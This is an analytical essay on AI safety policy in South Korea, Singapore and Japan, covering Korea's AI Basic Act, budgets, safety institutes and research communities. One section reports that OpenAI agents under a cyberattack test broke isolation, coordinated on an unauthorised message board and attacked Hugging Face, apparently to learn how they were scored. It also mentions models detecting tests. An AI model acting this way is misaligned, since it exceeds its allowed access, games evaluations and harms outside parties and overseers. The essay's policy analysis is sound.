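The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. No summit was near, so diplomacy does not explain the timing well. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) connects the law with domestic harms, including a chatbot suspended in 2021 for abusive language and a 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes.

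Those harms explain the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content, but not its duty on developers of the most powerful models. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*, that duty exists because highly advanced AI could become uncontrollable. Although the Act does not name this danger, the article makes it more likely that somebody had it in mind. But the article appeared a year after the vote and drew on the science ministry's announcement, so it is better evidence of what officials thought in 2026 than of what legislators thought in 2024.

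In South Korea, ministries and legislators moved first, with public money, whereas the funding explanation predicts that independent researchers and non-profit groups will do so once grants arrive.

### A frontier duty that applied to nobody

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials promised to keep regulation to a minimum, and the broadcaster SBS reported that about 1,800 of the country's estimated 2,500 AI companies came within the Act's scope. Most of them need to consider only labels or "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. The frontier duty applies to developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations, if the model also meets conditions on its design and risks. They must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and run a system for detecting and responding to safety incidents.

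The threshold of 10^26 operations is a total, not a rate. Seungmin Helen Lee gives it in operations per second, an easy mistake because the abbreviation FLOPs can mean either. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the threshold were a rate, the developer would need 100 billion such chips.

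The EU's law also has a technical threshold for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, although The Korea Herald described the threshold as a difference between the Korean and EU laws. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but none of this kind in South Korea.

In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model in the world met the Korean conditions. That was already doubtful, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. But developers seldom publish such figures, and the conditions on design and risk allowed officials to decide that a model above the threshold was still exempt.

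| Provision | In January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Officials said that no model met the conditions | No Korean developer had crossed it by 30 July, but the state was planning a model that probably would |
| Grace period | At least a year without investigations or penalties | Still running, with January 2027 as the earliest end and an extension possible |
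| Fines | At most ₩30 million (about $20,300), and only for ignoring an order to correct a fault | Same maximum in July, and no fines during the grace period |

Catch-up economics predicts a frontier duty like South Korea's, which costs domestic companies nothing. It shows foreign governments and customers that the country takes safety seriously, without slowing any Korean developer. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said in January that the goal was "not to stop AI development through regulation". He also admitted that the law was imperfect and had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion.

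Companies seem to have paid little attention to the frontier duty. Of the 461 online questions they had sent to the ministry's support desk by late September, 212 concerned transparency, according to ETNews. Only about ten companies had asked officials to confirm whether a system counted as high-impact, Seoul Shinmun reported. In October the country's main business federation asked for 19 changes to the Act. One complaint, according to Busan Ilbo, was that AI for a company's own staff faced the same rules as services for customers.

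### Mythos and the export control

Just before the shocks of 2026, policymakers were worrying about other things. On 31 March a group of legislators held a forum on revising the Act. According to ZDNet Korea, the main speaker talked about teenagers' still-developing judgement, chatbots that had harmed young people in America, and deepfakes made by schoolchildren. Six days earlier, the ministry had started its own review of issues such as the scope of the deepfake rules and the criteria for high-impact AI.

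A few days or weeks later, Anthropic previewed Mythos. In June the United States imposed an export control on the Mythos 5 version, which spread fears in South Korea that the best AI had become a strategic asset. Ha Jung-woo responded on 31 August, when he took over the day-to-day leadership of the presidential council on AI strategy (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He said that such controls could appear again at any time, which implies that the June one was no longer in force. He argued that countries with worse access to leading models could fall behind in national capability, so South Korea had to keep its own ability to build them.

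Ha's conclusion was unsurprising, since he had run an AI research centre at Naver Cloud, which builds models, but other officials reached it too. On 2 October Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, gave details of a plan to invest ₩4.7 trillion (about $3.5 billion) in a Korean frontier model. He said the government and the companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase since the Mythos preview. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) lists the main costs as ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and ₩800 billion for training data. The state would buy shares, possibly in a new company set up for the project, and private investors would have to match its investment.

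Canada's AI minister praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos, but in Seoul the model made ministers want one of their own. The distance explanation predicts that salience will rise when a shock reaches a country, but not which part of the shock people will notice. British testers had noticed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, while Ha's main worry was that Koreans might not be allowed to use it.

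The project could also pass the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the calculation above, 10,000 chips could do so in less than four months, and Vera Rubin chips should be faster than the ones in the example. The first Korean developer with frontier duties may therefore be one that the government partly owns. The ministry that enforces the law would then have a financial interest in the developer, and a state-funded institute would test its model. Honest testing would still be possible, but both arrangements would give officials a reason to hope for a good result.

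### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

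This loss of control was limited, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it found out. But Korean officials had named this kind of event in the institute's founding list of risks, and no Korean company or regulator could have prevented it.

The Korea Internet & Security Agency, a state body under the science ministry, reacted within about two months. By mid-September it was revising its *AI Security Guide*, first published in 2025, to include a checklist for companies that deploy agents. The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that the rules would focus on what agents are permitted to do and on tracing who is accountable for their actions. Officials also planned trials in telecommunications, health care and manufacturing. The newspaper called the new principles mandatory, but the agency described a guide,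 so companies may be free to ignore it.

The agency said the guide covered risks from agents in general and was not specifically aimed at high-performance models like those in the Hugging Face attack. A checklist could stop a hospital's booking agent from deleting records, but it would do little about agents that escape from a developer's test in another country.

The distance explanation predicts that technical agencies will be among the first to respond, and this one was, even though the victim was foreign. But its response fits responsible AI better, because the agency treated the incident as a lesson for companies that use agents.

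Legislators had started earlier. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to An Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Three of them concerned security:

- A bill of 25 June would make companies set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems.
- A bill of 21 July would require security reviews before public bodies use AI.
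- A bill of 3 August would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the bill on agents, which came more than two weeks earlier. Mythos, or simply the spread of agents, is a more likely cause. Of the three bills, the August one comes closest to regulating catastrophic risk. Its sponsors argued that the existing law lacked a proper system for managing high-risk models, although the frontier duty had been in force for six months. Other bills in the same batch would relax the labelling rules or protect workers and children.

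All nine were still at an early stage in August, and the amendments that had become law were mostly about promoting AI. One that passed in December 2025 required public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. It also exempted the officials who choose them from compensating their employer for any damage, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 개정안 국회 통과...국가AI전략위·AI연구소 법적 근거 마련*. The purchasing rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, though legislators had set the delay months before. An amendment that the cabinet approved in October made government contractors share their training data, Newspim reports.

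### People and money

The British institute's whole staff outnumbers South Korea's six technical evaluators by 33 to one, but its technical staff outnumbers them by about 17 to one. Even that ratio may be too high, because some of the British staff do research instead of testing models. The Korean institute's budget rose by about 23 per cent, from ₩7.2 billion in 2025 to ₩8.9 billion in 2026, if both figures cover the same costs.

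The most widely quoted spending figure comes from Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party legislator who wanted more spending on safety. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports Lee's analysis of the science ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027. The proposal allocated 224 times as much to models, computing and data as to safety and trust, which includes testing, deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment. The 2026 amounts below are calculated from the growth rates Lee gave.

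| Science ministry's AI spending | 2026 | 2027 proposal | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, computing and data | About ₩2.85 trillion | ₩6.15 trillion | 116% |
| Safety and trust | About ₩20 billion | ₩27.4 billion | 36% |
| Ratio | About 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 | |

The ratio had been 36 to 1 in 2024, so safety spending grew while its share of the total fell. The ratio partly reflects the price of chips, because testing models takes far fewer chips than training them. The plan included ₩3.85 trillion for computing, up from ₩2.08 trillion, but without that item the ratio would still have more than doubled, from about 38 to 1 in 2026 to about 84 to 1 in 2027. The ministry also proposed ₩250 billion for giving the public access to Korean chatbots and government agents, nine times its budget for safety and trust, according to Lee Kyung-tae's *과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*.

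Korea JoongAng Daily reported that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 addressed potential harms. It counted only projects that directly named adverse effects and had money to deal with them. For 2027, a science ministry official said the government's proposal included one such project, or more if projects on safety and reliability counted. The 2026 count leaves out the safety institute, whose budget is six times the two projects' combined ₩1.4 billion. One of the two projects runs a platform for reporting errors, rights violations and criminal misuse, and the other gathers evidence on social risks. Neither addresses catastrophic risk, so the figure is mainly evidence that the state also neglected the everyday harms of AI.

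A social scientist told the newspaper that research on the risks of AI struggles for funding because people think it makes no money quickly or obstructs industry. This would discourage a study of loss of control as much as a study of lonely teenagers, which is a problem for the view that the Korean government simply preferred responsible AI to catastrophic risk. The funding explanation is better documented than any national dislike of speculation, although it rests on one anonymous professor.

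The National Assembly passed the final budget late on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *National Assembly passes largest-ever budget, as DP and PPP come to agreement*. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) puts the ministry's total at ₩29.7 trillion, 24.8 per cent more than in 2026. The amount for AI stayed at the proposed ₩9.4 trillion. About ₩4.6 trillion of that is for chips, data and training people, and this money will start the frontier model project, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (2026). The difference from the ₩4.7 trillion announced in October is mainly due to rounding, since the September proposal had ₩3.85 trillion for chips and ₩800 billion for data, a total of ₩4.65 trillion.

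It is unclear whether the final budget kept the ₩27.4 billion for safety and trust. The ministry published only about two pages on that budget, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, and the published summaries do not list safety separately. The Assembly added ₩81.5 billion to the ministry's budget overall. Even if all of it had gone to safety and trust, the ratio would still have been about 56 to 1, higher than in 2024.

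The increase in AI spending has a cause unrelated to attitudes. Under the September plan, ₩8.3 trillion of the ministry's money came from a new government fund created to invest extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, while money from the ministry's ordinary budget fell. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI data centres need, so the worldwide race to build AI was helping to pay for the country's attempt to catch up.

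### Testing the national models

In 2025 the government started a competition to develop South Korea's best AI model. Three teams were in the third stage in October 2026, and officials planned to choose two finalists by the end of the year. Judging has taken place about every six months. The safety institute has tested models from the competition, but when its head, Kim Myung-joo, described the work to ZDNet Korea in November, he did not give a fixed schedule for the tests or say whether a team could lose its place because of poor safety results.

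The institute's testing continues between summits, covers Korean products, and gives its few evaluators regular practice with large models. The diplomatic explanation would not lead us to expect this, but catch-up economics explains it, since a government that intends to sell its models abroad needs to know their faults. Kim said he wanted other countries to recognise Korean test results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

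But he also asked for things that exporters have less reason to want. Besides access to new models before their release, he asked the government to build a testing facility sealed off from outside networks, where Korean companies could run AI without risking damage to other systems. Of the Korean proposals, this one best fits the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked an outside company during a test, because a sealed facility might have contained them and a checklist for deployed agents would not have.

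Kim also proposed that a person approve any action by an agent that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. Because people cannot watch every step, a second AI should monitor the first. He said companies should keep logs of what agents did and what instructions they received, and share information with Korean investigators when an accident abroad harms people in South Korea. He wanted to train private companies to test particular dangers, because expertise in chemical weapons differs from expertise in teenage addiction.

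A larger institute still could not stop a release. Kim said that the institute provides evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions. The law therefore matters more, but during the grace period the ministry could not punish the developer of a Korean model under the Act, even if an evaluator found and reported a dangerous ability in it.

Better testing would need little computing compared with the frontier project. Giving the institute 100 of the project's 10,000 chips would leave 99 per cent for training. The institute's five servers probably have about 40 chips, since a typical server holds eight. One per cent of the state's ₩4.7 trillion would also cover the institute's 2026 budget five times over.

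### Whether officials became more worried

Several changes between 2024 and 2026 could have made officials more worried. AI agents became able to act on their own for long periods, and some attacked a real company. The United States showed that it might restrict access to its best models. The institute that opened under President Yoon also kept growing under his successor, Lee Jae Myung, which is some evidence that its work had support beyond the government that wanted to host a summit.

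The institutions clearly grew, but it is harder to tell whether concern did. Officials already listed loss of control and superintelligence as dangers in 2024, so similar words in 2026 are not evidence of a change. Their proposals did become more specific, and by November 2026 Kim was asking for a sealed building and a right of access. Such requests are better evidence of concern than a list of risks, although he also had a professional interest in a larger institute.

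Ministers went less far. On 6 November the presidential council set up seven task forces, including one on the national response to superintelligence under Ha, according to OhmyNews. By June 2027 it must propose ten major additions to the national AI plan. "Response" could mean preparing for the danger or making sure South Korea gets its own superintelligence, and the government's slogan of "speed responsibility" is consistent with either. At the same meeting the finance minister named AI safety, financial markets and inequality as economic and social effects that deserved more attention.

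Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon made the economic argument for safety on 25 November, saying that a country's competitiveness would depend on how safely it could turn AI's autonomous decisions and actions into economic value, OhmyNews reports. At the same event, law professor Yoon Hye-seon argued that checks before release could no longer manage autonomous AI. She proposed licensing individual researchers, with different grades for different kinds of work, instead of approving each experiment or product. This would let the state control dangerous research, though she also meant it to make ordinary research easier.

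By 19 October, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, nearly five times as many per month as in the previous Assembly. The council classed 15 of them under safety and trust, 102 under misuse, and 157 under developing AI or spreading its use. These categories are broad, and a bill on misuse could concern a catastrophic cyberattack, but most of the growth in legislative interest plainly had causes other than catastrophic risk.

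There is little evidence about the public's attitudes. The surveys with Korean samples that asked about excitement and concern mostly predate the summer of 2026, and none asked about catastrophe. The cultural explanation predicts that ordinary people's attitudes would change little over two years, so public opinion is the part of the Korean record on which it could still be right.

The ministry's decision on the grace period for penalties, which can end on 22 January 2027, may be the strongest evidence of how much officials worry about loss of control. The ministry could extend the grace period for the labelling rules, which trouble many small companies, and end it for the frontier duty, which no Korean developer yet has to meet. This would barely affect the industry, so a government that feared loss of control would have little reason not to do it. If the ministry extends the grace period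 for everyone, the frontier duty will carry no penalties as the state begins training its own model.

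## Singapore and Japan: similar institutes, different growth

Japan and Singapore are both rich, both set up AI safety institutes in 2024, and neither had a company at the frontier of AI in late 2026. But by that autumn Singapore had a shared office for AI safety researchers, a paid fellowship and a branch of an American research group. In Japan, according to insiders, most people working on catastrophic risk were unpaid volunteers.

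### From product tests to agents

Singapore's government came to AI safety through commercial products. In May 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a pilot of AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. The AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members included Google, Microsoft and IBM, followed in June 2023, according to *Singapore*, an anonymous online compilation. In May 2025 officials published lessons from a pilot in testing generative AI applications, along with a starter kit based on them (PR Newswire, 2025). Testers of these applications, which are finished products such as a hospital's chatbot, check whether the product will fail its users and seldom examine whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities.

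The government then turned more of its attention to agents. IMDA launched a governance framework for them in January 2026 and has since updated it, according to Entarabi's *OpenAI Opens Its First Applied AI Lab Outside the US in Singapore*. The safety institute and its South Korean counterpart have tested whether agents can do routine work without leaking data. Singapore's institute also ran a contest in which people from 14 countries tried to extract data from AI applications in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes both projects, neither of which tested for loss of control.

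Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, explained the policy in commercial terms in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026). She said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would offer an environment of trust, which made safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She announced a scheme to accredit private testers, because companies that want their AI tested ask whom they can trust to do it. She discussed loss of control in two sentences, as part of cybersecurity, between scams and jobs.

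Still, she had raised it when doing so earned little credit. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where the American vice-president mocked safety concerns, she listed bias and loss of control as reasons people distrust AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. That May, *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described the city-state as a neutral hub that had kept AI safety under discussion. A government that promotes its country as a trusted place for AI has a reason to study any danger its customers might come to fear, including unlikely ones.

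### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has contributed to work on catastrophic risk mainly by hosting other people's discussions of it. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) lists a planning committee of eight, with three members at American universities, two at the Canadian institute Mila, two at Tsinghua University and one in Singapore. IMDA officials helped to coordinate the writing. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. They took part as individuals, so no government or company signed anything.

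Tegmark and colleagues divide research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Their definition of loss of control covers both people gradually giving up control and systems undermining it. They report broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, and wide disagreement about the next several years. Their recommendations include research on using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones and on estimating how often such oversight would fail.

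A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and the revised document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was its third lead writer. It still concludes that current systems cannot cause a full loss of control, but it describes two new obstacles to preventing one. Models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Developers also use AI to supervise the AI they are building, so their staff may not understand how their own oversight works. The document recommends that researchers define clear red lines and find ways to check the AI supervisors.

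The revision also gives more space to open-weight models, which Casper and Mindermann estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so they recommend that testers retrain it for harm before its release and measure what it can then do. They moved society's resilience to AI failures from a subsection on control to a fourth main part, because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

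Research on open-weight models suits a country without a frontier lab. But the lead writers work at Harvard, Cambridge and a Beijing-based organisation, so the text is poor evidence of what Singaporeans think about catastrophe. It is much better evidence that officials there were willing to have the government fund and publicly support work on the subject.

### The hub and its foreign members

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened as a shared workspace and event venue for people working on AI safety. Members at its launch party included people from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society, four non-profits with roots abroad. Miro Plueckebaum contributed to the 2025 Consensus under the hub's name, so the hub existed by April 2025.

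At about that time the local scene was still "nascent", according to its members' funding proposal, Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*, which asked donors to pay for a student bootcamp in June 2025. The organisers hoped that early successes would win lasting support from government agencies. Some of that support arrived when IMDA backed a workshop on the Consensus that the hub held with two other non-profits, according to Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. In May 2026 Teo said that the hub was working with IMDA and the United Nations Development Programme.

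The hub also incubates projects. One of them, Neo Research, published an independent audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that drew coverage in the Chinese media, Ajay reports. Another is a prototype for verifying inference, which means checking what a computer running an AI model is doing, such as whether it is using the model its operator claims. Rival governments could use such checks to police an agreement. The prototype featured at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

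The first paid full-time fellows there started in September. SASH's Singapore AI Safety Fellowship offered S$5,000 a month (about US$3,900) for eleven weeks, plus housing, travel, a mentor and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. The stipend was higher than the average monthly salary of a mid-career researcher in Japan, which Koskinen puts at about US$3,300. The mentors came from Chinese and Western institutions, including Tsinghua, Fudan and Oxford.

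FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore on 30 July 2026. The press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), calls it the group's first physical presence outside the United States, although one of its staff had been a member of the hub since the launch. FAR.AI had already worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on a 2025 paper about securing agents, and with Mohan Kankanhalli, a National University of Singapore professor who sits on the Consensus's steering committee. In their first joint tests, FAR.AI and IMDA are studying how chatbots persuade people, and IMDA is interested in vulnerable users. That is a responsible-AI question, though AI persuasion also matters for loss of control.

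### Who moved first

The table puts the main steps in order.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Pilot of AI Verify | Government |
| 2024 | Safety institute; a framework that calls for research on controlling models | Government |
| By April 2025 | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Researchers, many from foreign non-profits |
| April 2025 | First Consensus meeting | Government as host, mostly foreign scientists as planners |
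| Late 2025 | Paper on securing agents | Cyber Security Agency and FAR.AI |
| January 2026 | Governance framework for agents | Government |
| May 2026 | Second Consensus meeting; scheme to accredit testers | Government, with foreign scientists |
| July 2026 | FAR.AI's office | Foreign non-profit |
| September 2026 | First paid fellowship | Hub |

The government acted first, foreign researchers came next, and the largest visible foreign commitment came last. This order makes it hard to argue that foreign donors created official interest. The government was also not just responding to local campaigners, since its 2024 framework already mentioned autonomous replication.

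Foreign money may have arrived earlier than the table suggests. If a foreign donor paid the hub's first rent, that money predates the first Consensus meeting. FAR.AI's grants for events also go back to April 2024, and it may have spent some of them in Asia. But even on those dates, donors arrived after the government had begun testing products and had addressed control of advanced models in writing. Donors seem to have built on this work once they had a host. Teo said in 2026 that people had offered to fund research projects the Consensus had prioritized.

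Foreign researchers probably had the most influence on which risks Singapore studied. Without them, IMDA might have kept to testing chatbots for bias and data leaks, which is still most of what the state tests. The scientists it invited introduced the topic of loss of control and gave Singapore a role that larger countries were neglecting.

### Japan's chain of command

Japan's institute answers to several layers of government. The prime minister heads the Cabinet Office, which is at the top with its AI Strategy Headquarters. Below it, the industry ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency guide the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), whose general task is to strengthen the country's computing skills and systems. The institute's secretariat has been inside the IPA since February 2024.

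Koskinen says this arrangement constrains the institute. By his account, METI and the IPA mainly want to attract AI investment, which in practice includes making it easier for foreign developers to do business and train models in Japan, and the politicians above them know little about the technology. The institute hosts discussions, writes guides and passes information between government and industry. Each of its teams has one to ten people and must produce a report about once a year.

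Many leaders of Japan's institute also keep their jobs as executives at large companies, a common practice in Japanese public bodies. The first director, Akiko Murakami, was an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan. Koskinen says this leaves leaders little time and creates a possible conflict of interest. Companies also lend staff to the secretariat, as ministries do. Britain's institute also hired from companies, but its recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind left those jobs. A Japanese executive who publicised an alarming result might embarrass a customer or supplier of their own company.

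Japan's AI Promotion Act does little to push the institute towards harder questions. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025 to encourage AI research and use. The Act created the AI Strategy Headquarters and lets the government study harms and advise companies, but it sets no penalties. If the institute found a dangerous model, it could inform ministers, who could ask the developer to act.

These complaints come from someone whose community has received no money from the institute, and the institute's staff might describe their work differently. Koskinen concedes that they have helped establish Japan as a neutral party in international discussions, which might one day help the United States and China cooperate. Singapore's institute also has commercial aims, since IMDA promotes the industry. But Singapore divided the work between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University,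 a research centre that runs on a $50 million grant from the National Research Foundation, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. A university centre can hire people specifically to do research, whereas Koskinen says that Japan's institute recruits much of its staff through ordinary government channels and that many of them have no particular interest in AI safety.

Outside the government, Japan may have more people working on AI safety than Singapore. The groups on Koskinen's list add up to about 100 people, though some probably belong to more than one group. Researchers at one of the groups, Shiba AI, have presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. Hardly anyone in these groups is paid, and one group, AGI Hub, employs a single person for $1,250 a month.

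### A research strategy or money

Ajay works for a Tokyo company under contract to the institute and the Cabinet Office. In 2026 he argued that Japan mainly lacked what he calls field strategy, a plan for which research problems a country should specialize in. Asian middle powers, he says, have no chips to bargain with and cannot match American or Chinese salaries, and their companies are adopting foreign models faster than governments can write rules. He also thinks that research into how models work internally is progressing too slowly to help regulators soon. In his view, this leaves these countries with the work of checking models built by others, and those that recognized this early now have something to offer researchers.

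Singapore is his main example, since it published priorities, revised them a year later and then did work that matched them. He also cites South Korea, quoting a representative of its safety institute who said that it evaluates the performance and safety of every model in the national competition every six months. He saw nobody from Japan's institute on the panels at FAR.AI's events or the Shanghai conference. He wants a strategy to come before any new money.

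Koskinen's first argument for funding is that trained researchers left because nobody could pay them. His more important argument for this dispute is that persuading the institute or the Cabinet Office to change course would take a lot of personal networking, which nobody he knows will do unpaid. If he is right, Japan cannot get a strategy until someone funds that work.

Ajay's best evidence is the institute's budget, which had not yet led to a published evaluation of a frontier model. But most of the money was new, so it may be too early to judge. Singapore also had money as well as a strategy, since the state had funded the Digital Trust Centre and IMDA before it convened anyone.

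Ajay and Koskinen are partly talking about different organisations. Ajay mostly means the state, which has money but hasn't stated a research niche, and Koskinen means the volunteers, who run projects without salaries. Both diagnoses can be correct, but they conflict over whether a new grant to the volunteers would achieve much if the government still published no research priorities. Ajay has a stake in the answer because his company would probably gain if the government took on more testing, but he is also criticising his employer's client, which makes him more credible.

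### Signs of change in Japan

In July 2026 a major Japanese newspaper put the Hugging Face incident on its front page. Ajay was struck that the article cited material that AI safety specialists read, and he takes this as a sign that the public understands the basics better than ministers do. One front page shows that editors expected readers to care that day, but it is weak evidence that the interest lasted.

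The institute's contract is better evidence, because it costs money and will last longer than the news coverage. Ajay's company is building an environment for evaluating frontier models and a framework for safely testing models like Mythos. This resembles the sealed facility that Kim Myung-joo wanted for South Korea. Because Mythos is known for its cyberattack capabilities, the first Japanese tests may focus more on cyberattacks than on loss of control.

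In its AI Basic Plan of December 2025, months before Mythos, the Japanese government ordered an immediate doubling of the institute's staff. The shocks of 2026 therefore cannot explain the new posts, though they may change what the new staff do. The institute also has a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, which could help it get access to models.

Japan had a smaller presence at the second Consensus meeting. Its institute had two contributors in 2025, including Murakami, and one in 2026. The Singapore hub went from one contributor to three, or four counting Neo Research. Attendance depends on schedules and invitations as well as interest, so these numbers are only weak evidence of a trend.

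### What the comparison can separate

Some possible causes are present in both countries. The Star's *OpenAI starts hiring in Singapore for second Asia office* (2024) reports that OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024 and its second in Singapore. A developer's local office is therefore not enough to start a community. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* reports that OpenAI chose Singapore over Tokyo and Seoul for its first applied AI lab abroad, but that was in 2026, after most of the growth had begun. Both countries also have a state-funded institute hosted by an agency that promotes industry, so state money isn't enough to start a community either, and such a host doesn't necessarily prevent one.

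The remaining differences are the use of English, the size of the state, openness to foreign staff, the institute's place in government, and culture. Any one of them, or any combination, could explain the contrast, and comparing only two countries cannot rule any of these explanations out. The third column of the table uses other countries to narrow the choice.

| Difference | Singapore and Japan | Evidence from elsewhere |
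|---|---|---|
| English | Officials and researchers work in English in Singapore, mostly in Japanese in Japan | English is not sufficient: Ajay thinks India has the same lack of strategy as Japan |
| Size of the state | About 6 million people and short lines of command, against more than 120 million and several layers | A small state is not necessary: South Korea's institute grew with 52 million people |
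| Openness to foreign staff | Foreign non-profits helped to fill the hub; many foreigners who try Japan leave | Little, because few Asian countries have tried to attract such researchers |
| Place in government | Digital regulator and a university, against an IT agency under METI | South Korea's institute is part of a research institute and tests models regularly |
| Culture | Mixed Chinese, Malay and Indian heritage, against Shinto and Buddhist | The traits have barely changed, while the work grew within about three years |

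English probably helps non-profits more than government bodies. The international field uses English for its papers, grant forms and courses, and Koskinen reports that the organisers of one technical course in Tokyo struggle to find English-speaking student groups. In the Philippines, where officials also work in English, small safety groups got a hearing in Congress. South Korea's growth was mostly inside the state, whose staff could work in Korean and translate when needed.

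The effects of a state's size and its organisation are hard to separate. A minister in Singapore can open a conference, mention the local safety hub and announce a scheme run by her own agency in one speech, while Japan would need the Cabinet Office, METI and the IPA to agree. But Japan acted quickly on AI when it launched the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7, so its layers of government do not prevent speed when a prime minister wants something. A few enthusiastic officials may have more influence in a small country.

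The comparison is least useful for testing cultural explanations. Hofstede's scores for the two countries would fit either one moving first. A more specific explanation is that *sontaku*, the practice of anticipating a superior's unspoken wishes, keeps Japanese officials quiet about catastrophe. This fits Koskinen's description of the institute, but so does an ordinary career incentive to stay quiet, since staff on loan from a company or ministry expect to return to it.

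Some of this could be tested within a few years. Ajay teaches the same technical course in Tokyo, Taipei and Hong Kong. He could record how many students in each city were still working on AI safety a year later, and why the others had stopped. This would compare places with different languages, visa rules and local jobs while keeping the teacher and material the same, though groups of twenty would show only large differences. Japan's planned hiring offers a bigger sample. If the institute recruits a hundred people from outside the civil service, gives them permanent posts and lets them choose their own research, the subjects they choose will be better evidence about culture than anything its current staff have written.
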